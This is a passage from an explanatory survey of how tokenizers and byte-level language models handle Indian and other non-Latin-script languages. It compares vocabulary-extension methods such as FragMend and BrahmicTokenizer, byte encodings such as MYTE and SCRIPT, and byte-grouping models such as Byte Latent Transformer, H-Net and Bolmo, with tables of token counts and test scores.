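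Rana and colleagues used averaging to replace the whole tokenizer of Llama-3.2-1B with MUTANT-Indic. They then trained the embeddings and the output layer on 40 billion tokens and left the other weights unchanged. The new model averaged 0.57 on four tests in Indian languages, compared with 0.58 for the original. On MMLU, an English test of general knowledge, the score fell from 0.32 to 0.29. The new model used fewer tokens and kept most of the original's accuracy.

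### Choosing tokens from inside the model

In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to add tokens that takes fewer resources. They first measured fragmentation on parallel text in 111 languages, using the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Odia took about ten times as many tokens as English, although the translations have a similar number of characters, and Hindi took more than four times as many. A language's script predicted its token count better than the amount of text available in that language did. Odia and Burmese, which Alibaba lists as supported, took more tokens relative to English than Amharic and Māori, which it doesn't list.

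Developers usually add the most frequent strings in the new language. Mehta and colleagues instead added strings that the model already seemed to recognise when it received them in pieces. They started from Tokens2Words, a method that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2025. For the name "Layla", which the tokenizer splits into L·ay·la, it works as follows:

1. The model processes the pieces, and the researchers record its internal state at the last piece in every layer.
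2. They insert each recorded state into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, in the place where the word would stand.
3. If the model writes "Layla", the state must contain the whole word, and they add the word to the vocabulary.
4. They compute the starting embedding from the state in the earliest layer where this worked.
5. They train the embeddings on a small amount of text in the language.

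The fourth step needs a conversion, because the states in a given layer and the embeddings don't use the same coordinates. For layer $l$, the method finds the rotation $T_l$ that best turns the states $h_t^{\,l}$ of existing tokens into their known embeddings $e_t$, and applies it to the state for the new word:

$$T_l = \arg\min_{T^\top T = I} \sum_t \lVert h_t^{\,l}\, T - e_t \rVert^2 \qquad e_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{new}}^{\,l}\, T_l$$

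It fits a separate rotation for the output rows.

Tokens2Words can add only whole words that occur in the training text, which limits how many tokens it saves. Mehta and colleagues found that models also assemble parts of a word before the whole word. For example, "Lay" could be recovered from the first layer, but "Layla" only from the fifth. Their method, FragMend, adds these parts to the vocabulary along with whole words. With only 1,000 text sequences, it added two to three times as many entries as Tokens2Words and made tokenization up to three times as efficient for languages such as Burmese.

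The researchers had to filter out very short pieces because a new token of one or two characters can match in the middle of a word and prevent the tokenizer from using a longer token there. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, for FragMend with and without the short pieces.

| Language | All pieces | Without pieces shorter than three characters |
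|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 44.7 | 47.1 |
| Gujarati | 55.0 | 68.2 |
| Odia | 49.0 | 62.5 |
| Burmese | 54.4 | 62.1 |

With the same new tokens, starting values from Tokens2Words led to scores about 20 points higher than simpler methods did in several languages with non-Latin scripts. In languages written in Latin letters, plain averaging worked best. Tokens2Words also did badly in languages the model doesn't support, such as Amharic, which are among those that most need it. This is presumably because the model's internal states contain less about their words.

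These gains are relative to other ways of extending the vocabulary. The aim is to use fewer tokens than the unmodified model while losing as little accuracy as possible. FragMend used fewer tokens than Tokens2Words in all 14 languages tested. This caused no further loss of accuracy in Gujarati, Hindi or Serbian, and a small one in Odia and Burmese.

Choosing tokens this way also gave a better balance of savings and accuracy than choosing frequent strings with BPE. But Qwen3 uses the letters-only word rule. If the BPE versions kept that rule, they could not merge across vowel signs, which would have put them at a disadvantage in scripts such as Gujarati and Odia.

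Mehta and colleagues did not test romanised text. Their results for languages written in Latin letters suggest that it would gain less than text in a badly fragmented script. Spelling variation would be another difficulty, because the vocabulary would need a separate entry for each common spelling of a word.

### Refilling entries that no text uses

Some entries in an existing vocabulary may be useless for a developer's target languages, so a larger vocabulary isn't always necessary. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) describes a smaller version of GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k, rebuilt for English, three other European languages, code and 11 Indian languages.

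Shravan first cut the vocabulary from 200,019 entries to 131,072 by removing tokens for nine scripts, including Chinese, Arabic, Cyrillic and Thai. This cut requires removing 68,947 tokens, but the paper lists only 38,345 and does not explain the other 30,602.

Shravan then tokenized about a billion tokens of text, mostly in Indian languages, and found 2,372 remaining entries that the text never or almost never used. Of these, 2,215 went to tokens in a single Indian script, and most of the rest to Indian numerals. Each new entry went to the script where it would save the most tokens:

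| Script | New entries | All entries in that script afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Odia | 663 | 725 |
| Gurmukhi, used for Punjabi | 328 | 652 |
| Malayalam | 225 | 1,908 |
| Gujarati | 203 | 1,832 |
| Kannada | 177 | 1,497 |
| Devanagari | 173 | 4,165 |
| Bengali, also used for Assamese | 155 | 2,292 |
| Telugu | 153 | 1,508 |
| Tamil | 138 | 1,130 |

Parity-aware BPE gives priority to the worst-covered language. In a simulation, applying the same rule to scripts saved only 0.03 percent fewer tokens than choosing for efficiency alone. When some scripts have hardly any vocabulary entries, the fair choice is almost the same as the efficient one.

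The paper's main result is that the new tokenizer uses 26.7 percent fewer tokens on Indian-language text than Mistral's Tekken tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Comparing the new tokenizer with o200k, its starting point, better shows what the rebuilding achieved. The table shows tokens per word on FLORES.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | English | Hindi | Tamil | Punjabi | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
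| o200k | 200,019 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 3.15 | 2.72 | 6.79 |
| BrahmicTokenizer | 131,072 | 1.24 | 1.64 | 3.12 | 2.60 | 4.13 |
| Tekken | 131,072 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 3.59 | 3.20 | 18.18 |
| Sarvam-30B | 262,144 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 1.63 | 1.97 |

Odia improved by 39 percent. Over the other ten Indian languages the average fell by only about 1 percent, from 2.73 to 2.71, so most of the advantage over Tekken comes from merges OpenAI had already made. The rebuilt tokenizer matches o200k on these languages with a third fewer entries, but it handles languages in the removed scripts worse, including Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, and Sinhala. The new entries also weren't ideally chosen, since 569 of the 2,156 new merges never applied to any of the text Shravan used to select them.

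Shravan calls the tokenizer a drop-in replacement for o200k, meaning that existing training software can load it without changes. A trained model would still have to learn the new tokens before switching to it. Shravan did not train a model, so there is no evidence yet about the tokenizer's effect on accuracy.

The paper reports no test on romanised text either. Romanised Hindi probably takes about as many tokens as it does with o200k, because the new merges are for Indian scripts. It could take more if the tokens removed without explanation included some in Latin letters.

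### When a larger vocabulary isn't worth it

Two studies of Llama models advise against adding tokens to the vocabulary. *LLaMA Beyond English* (2024) adapted Llama to Chinese and concluded that extending the vocabulary may not be suitable when the further training covers only tens of billions of tokens. *LLaMAX* (2024), which adapted Llama to translate more than 100 languages, tested different numbers of new tokens for individual languages. It found that adding too many can shift the focus of training, and judged the existing vocabulary adequate.

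These conclusions concern model quality, and a vocabulary that is adequate for quality can still cost users several times as much per sentence. The experiment by Rana and colleagues is compatible with both studies, since after 40 billion tokens of further training their model was about as accurate as before, with shorter sequences. Neither study provides evidence about romanised text.

Extra entries also make a model larger. A vocabulary of $V$ entries and a width of $d$ needs $V \times d$ weights, or twice that if the input and output tables are separate. According to the sizes that Pant and colleagues list, the two tables of Llama-3.1-8B hold about 1.05 billion of its 8.03 billion weights. Adding 32,000 tokens to Llama-3.1-8B, whose width is 4,096, would require

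$$2 \times 32{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \approx 262 \text{ million}$$

more weights, an increase of 3.3 percent.

Computation per token would rise by only about 1.7 percent, because the model calculates a score for every row of the output table but looks up only one row of the input table. English users would get nothing in return for this increase, but a short Nepali text would take about 60 percent less computation with the repaired word rule and the 32,000 new merges that Chaudhary gave Llama 3's tokenizer. However, the smaller Llama model that Chaudhary extended in this way predicted Nepali worse than the same model with its original tokenizer.

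## Models that read bytes

Any fixed vocabulary has a limited number of entries to divide among languages. A model that reads bytes doesn't need such a vocabulary, because the 256 possible byte values can encode any text. It has no unknown words, and a misspelling changes only a few bytes. If someone types "kb" for the Hindi "kab" ("when"), the model still receives the "k" and the "b".

UTF-8 uses more bytes per character for some scripts than for others, though. The Nepali word नेपाली takes 18 bytes, while "nepali" takes 6. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (2026) explains that UTF-8's two-byte codes cover only 1,920 code points, which are assigned to scripts early in Unicode's list. Most later scripts, including those of India, need three bytes per character. Romanising almost any text in these scripts therefore gives a byte model a shorter sequence.

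*MYTE* (Limisiewicz, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) reports that FLORES sentences average 131 bytes in English and 305 in low-resource languages with non-Latin scripts. The worst-served language needs about 3.5 times as many bytes as English. That is far below the 17-fold gap that CLEAR found for tokens, mainly because an English sentence grows from about 26 tokens to 131 bytes. Bytes can widen the gap for languages that tokenizers already cover well. Hindi takes 1.57 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but probably well over twice as many bytes.

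### ByT5 and its cost

Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021), in *ByT5*, adapted Google's multilingual model mT5 to read bytes, with few other changes. Vocabulary tables hold two thirds of the weights in the second-smallest mT5 but almost none in the ByT5 of the same size, so the researchers used those weights to enlarge the rest of the network. They also made the part that reads the input three times as deep as the part that writes the output. They suspect the reading part needs the extra depth because it has to learn which letter sequences form words, without a table of tokens to start from.

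The ByT5 paper includes one test on romanised text, in which ByT5 and mT5 converted single words from the Dakshina dataset, in 12 South Asian languages, from Latin letters to native script. ByT5 got 9.6 to 10.6 percent of the characters wrong, depending on model size, and mT5 got 16.6 to 20.7 percent wrong. The smallest ByT5, with 300 million weights, beat the largest mT5, with 12.9 billion. However, converting spelling suits a model that reads letters, and the test doesn't measure whether the model understands romanised sentences. In TokSuite, the byte model's results on romanised text were mixed.

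ByT5 needs about 1.2 times as many operations as mT5 for an input of the same length, but length is measured in bytes for ByT5 and in tokens for mT5. Since an mT5 token covers 4.1 bytes on average, ByT5 needs nearly five times as much computation for the same text. When run, ByT5 was 1.5 to 2.6 times slower at converting single words and 6.4 to 9.5 times slower at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A limit of 1,024 bytes holds 1,024 Latin letters but only about 341 Devanagari characters.

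### Shorter codes for other scripts

One way to make byte sequences shorter and more equal is to replace UTF-8. Limisiewicz and colleagues did this with MYTE, which gives common parts of words their own short codes:

1. A program called Morfessor, which splits words into parts without needing labelled examples, found 4,096 word parts in each of 99 languages. Every language got the same number, however much text it had.
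2. To free some codes, the researchers replaced each capital letter with a lower-case letter and a marker. This released 26 byte values, one of which became the marker. The others could begin codes for word parts.
3. They sorted the word parts into eight groups of scripts. In each group, the 64 most useful parts received two-byte codes, the next 4,096 received three-byte codes, and the rest received four-byte codes.
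4. When converting a text, MYTE replaces each listed part with its code and leaves everything else in UTF-8.

If the Hindi list of word parts includes पानी ("water"), the word takes two to four bytes instead of 12. The word parts came from Wikipedia, where Hindi is written in Devanagari, so the romanised form "paani" probably has no code of its own and keeps most of its five bytes. The table shows average lengths on FLORES.

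| Languages | UTF-8 bytes | MYTE bytes | UTF-8, relative to English | MYTE, relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 131 | 109 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latin script, little data | 147 | 128 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Other scripts, much data | 212 | 141 | 1.62 | 1.29 |
| Other scripts, little data | 305 | 145 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Santali, script not on the lists | 365 | 365 | 2.80 | 3.35 |

MYTE made Burmese text almost 70 percent shorter but Chinese text only 1 percent shorter. Santali text stayed the same length but became longer relative to English, which shows that MYTE, like a tokenizer's vocabulary, favours the scripts its developers included. They could still add more scripts, because some codes are unused.

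Limisiewicz and colleagues also trained models on MYTE and compared them with ByT5 models they had trained themselves. The MYTE models were faster and much better at predicting text in non-Latin scripts. But the largest ByT5 model predicted text worse than the smaller ones did, so the baseline may have been poor. After fine-tuning on languages with little data, MYTE scored higher than ByT5 on answering questions (75.3 compared with 73.2), but slightly lower on finding names (80.8 compared with 81.5) and much lower on turning requests into structured commands (19.6 compared with 25.1).

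*BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (Land and Arnett, 2025) describes SCRIPT, an encoding that gives every character exactly two symbols: one for its block, such as Devanagari letters and marks, and one for its index within that block. SCRIPT uses 468 block symbols and 1,448 index symbols. पानी therefore takes 8 symbols, while its romanised spelling, "paani", takes 10. SCRIPT is a starting point for BPE. Because letters and marks share a block, a tokenizer that splits text at block boundaries does not cut Nepali words at their vowel signs.

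*Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) introduces an encoding that switches between UTF-8 and UTF-16, which stores most characters in two bytes. For 39 languages written mostly in three-byte characters, this shortened the text by 29 to 33 percent, close to the one third expected from replacing three bytes with two. The Gini coefficient for inequality between languages fell from 0.208 with UTF-8 to 0.150 with the new encoding. MYTE reached 0.118, and combining the two methods gave 0.093. The benefit was smaller for BPE tokenizers built on these encodings, where the coefficient was 0.205 for ordinary bytes, 0.183 for the new encoding and 0.179 for SCRIPT.

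### Grouping bytes that are easy to predict

The other approach keeps UTF-8 but groups the bytes inside the model. These groups, usually called patches, don't come from a fixed list. A small network reads the bytes and combines each patch into one representation. A large network, which does most of the computation, runs once per patch, and another small network turns its output back into bytes.

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, proposed starting a new group wherever the next byte is hard to predict. A separate small language model gives each possible byte $v$ a probability $P(v)$, and the uncertainty about byte $i$, called its entropy, is

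$$H_i = -\sum_v P(v)\log_2 P(v)$$

A new group starts at byte $i$ if $H_i$ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 2 bits and the text is "paani". After "pa", a small model that has learned romanised Hindi might give "a" a probability of one half, and "n" and "r" a quarter each. The entropy is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits, so no new group starts. A model trained mostly on English might give eight letters equal probability, which makes 3 bits and starts a new group. With invented figures for the other letters, the whole word comes out as follows:

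| Small model's training | p | a | a | n | i | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much romanised Hindi | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | paani |
| Mostly English | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | pa·a·n·i |

The large network runs once for the word in the first case and four times in the second.

Longer groups save computation. The Llama 3 tokenizer averages 4.4 bytes per token, so with groups of 8 bytes the large network runs about 45 percent less often. The researchers also trained two models with 8 billion parameters, one on bytes and one with the Llama 3 tokenizer, using the same amount of computation for each. The byte model averaged 61.1 on seven English tests and the tokenizer model 60.0. The byte model was trained with groups of about 4.5 bytes, and the researchers lowered the threshold for the tests, which improved its scores but made the groups even shorter. Its small lead therefore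 came without the 45 percent saving.

### Learned borders and borrowed ones

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, let the model learn where groups should start. Their design, H-Net, compares its representations of neighbouring bytes and calculates a border score:

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\bigr)$$

Here $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are lists of numbers computed from byte $t$ and the byte before it. The cosine between them is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A new group starts at byte $t$ if the score is at least 0.5. A cosine of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1, so byte $t$ stays in the current group, while a cosine of −0.4 gives a score of 0.7, so byte $t$ starts a new one.

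Training adjusts these representations along with the rest of the model. A penalty pushes the average group length towards a chosen target, since the model could otherwise put a border at every byte or almost nowhere. H-Net can also combine these groups into larger ones in a further stage. The targets multiply, so two stages with a target of 3 each give an overall target of 9 bytes per group (*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, 2026).

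With equal data and computation, a two-stage H-Net averaged 58.2 on seven English tests, compared with 55.5 for a 1.3-billion-parameter model with GPT-2's tokenizer. On a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to, H-Net scored 66.3 and a model with the Llama 3 tokenizer scored 59.9, where guessing would score 50.

Training a byte-level model from scratch takes a lot of computation. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) instead converted Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in two stages. First they kept Olmo's large network fixed and trained new byte-level parts to reproduce its behaviour, including where its tokenizer would split the text. Then they trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens of text, less than 1 percent of the amount typically used to train a model from scratch.

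Earlier byte models couldn't copy a tokenizer's borders exactly, because a tokenizer uses the text after a border to place it. For example, it may end a token after "Wor" in "Wor!" but not in "World!". Bolmo's border predictor looks one byte ahead when reading a prompt, which is enough to match over 99 percent of the tokenizer's decisions. When generating text, Bolmo predicts each byte together with whether a group of bytes ends there.

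| Test | Bolmo | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Writing code | 40.7 | 39.5 |
| Handling characters in several languages | 71.6 | 55.1 |

Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining losses to continued training in general. Part of the gain on character-level tasks comes from spelling exercises in Bolmo's training data, although Bolmo still outperformed Olmo when Olmo was trained on the same data.

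### Noise and translation

Two of the papers use versions of HellaSwag, an English test with four options per question, in which the letters have been altered. Llama 3.1 is a useful comparison for the byte model because it reads tokens and was trained on 16 times as much text.

| Alteration | Llama 3 tokenizer | Byte Latent Transformer | Llama 3.1 | GPT-2 tokenizer | H-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
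| None | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| Letters dropped | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Letters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 43.0 | 61.7 |
| Spaced-out capitals | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 | 31.6 | 31.1 |

The byte models did better in nearly every row than the tokenizer models trained on comparable data. But Llama 3.1, which had much more training, nearly matched the Byte Latent Transformer, averaging 64.3 against 65.1 over the five alterations, so more training can largely make up for the tokenizer. Pagnoni and colleagues report the Byte Latent Transformer's average as 64.3, but their five scores average 65.1. For romanised text, the dropped-letters row is the most relevant, since people often leave out vowels. The byte models led by only about 4 points there, less than on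 random capitals.

The same two Llama-sized models also translated between English and 27 other languages. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Language | Into English, tokens | Into English, bytes | From English, tokens | From English, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 4.7 | 12.7 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Georgian | 1.7 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Odia | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Hindi | 20.7 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
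| Thai | 17.9 | 18.1 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Vietnamese | 31.2 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 23.7 |
| Average of 27 | 12.1 | 14.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |

The Bengali result is some of the better evidence that heavy fragmentation lowers accuracy, because both models trained on the same collection of text and the Llama 3 tokenizer uses 7.9 tokens per Bengali word. But the models also differ in design, and Odia gained little even though tokenizers usually split it badly. Most of the large gains are in languages where neither model translates well, and writing in Thai and Vietnamese got worse.

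*Scratchpad Patching* (2026) suggests that grouping bytes worsens multilingual performance. In its comparison, a model that processed every byte separately performed best and most consistently across languages, while the tokenizer model did poorly on average. Models that grouped bytes did worse than the pure byte model, but the paper's method, which adds computation within groups, narrowed the gap.

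### Why large developers still use tokens

Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied on subword tokens. OpenAI still used them in late 2026, as GPT-6.1's vocabulary of about 200,000 entries shows.

Speed is one likely reason. Bolmo writes about 125 bytes per second and Olmo 3 about 150 when both divide text equally finely. Bolmo becomes faster only when its groups average about 6.6 bytes. Those measurements used one request at a time, whereas commercial providers process many together. Processing requests together is harder when groups vary in length, because texts with the same number of bytes can have different numbers of groups. Bolmo and H-Net also still write one byte at a time, even though the large network runs less often. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) describes work on predicting several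 bytes at once.

### Whether grouping favours large languages again

The large network runs more often when a text is split into more groups, so the number of groups largely determines how much computation the text takes, as the number of tokens does in other models. A language can be at a disadvantage here in three ways.

The Byte Latent Transformer divides text in a language with little training data into shorter groups of bytes because that text is harder to predict, as in the "paani" example. Bolmo learns where to divide text from Olmo's tokenizer, so a Nepali word that Olmo splits into many tokens becomes about as many groups, unless further training makes the groups longer.

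H-Net's target length can cause a different problem because it is set in bytes, regardless of content. If every language had 6-byte groups, an average English sentence of 131 bytes would need about 22 groups. A sentence of 305 bytes, the average for languages with little data and a non-Latin script, would need about 51. The second sentence would still be 2.33 times as long as the first, the same ratio as in UTF-8 bytes.

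Measurements of group length are limited. With the same target of 9 bytes, H-Net's groups averaged 6.9 bytes in English and 5.8 bytes, or about two characters, in Chinese. A Chinese text would therefore need about 19 percent more groups than an English text with the same number of bytes. But Hwang and colleagues trained a separate model for each language, so these results don't show how long the groups would be in a model trained on both. Minixhofer and colleagues say it is unclear how much models of this kind inherit UTF-8's bias towards Latin letters.

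*MAGNET* (2024) offers a remedy, which *The Right Byte First* (2026) summarises. The model has a separate border predictor for each script, and developers set each script's target so that equivalent texts have about the same number of groups. In the example above, a target of 14 bytes per group would reduce the 305-byte sentence to about 22 groups. Romanised Hindi would gain less, because it would share a predictor with English and every other language in Latin letters. It is close to English in byte length, so the target would be about right, but the predictor would have learned where to put borders mostly from other languages.
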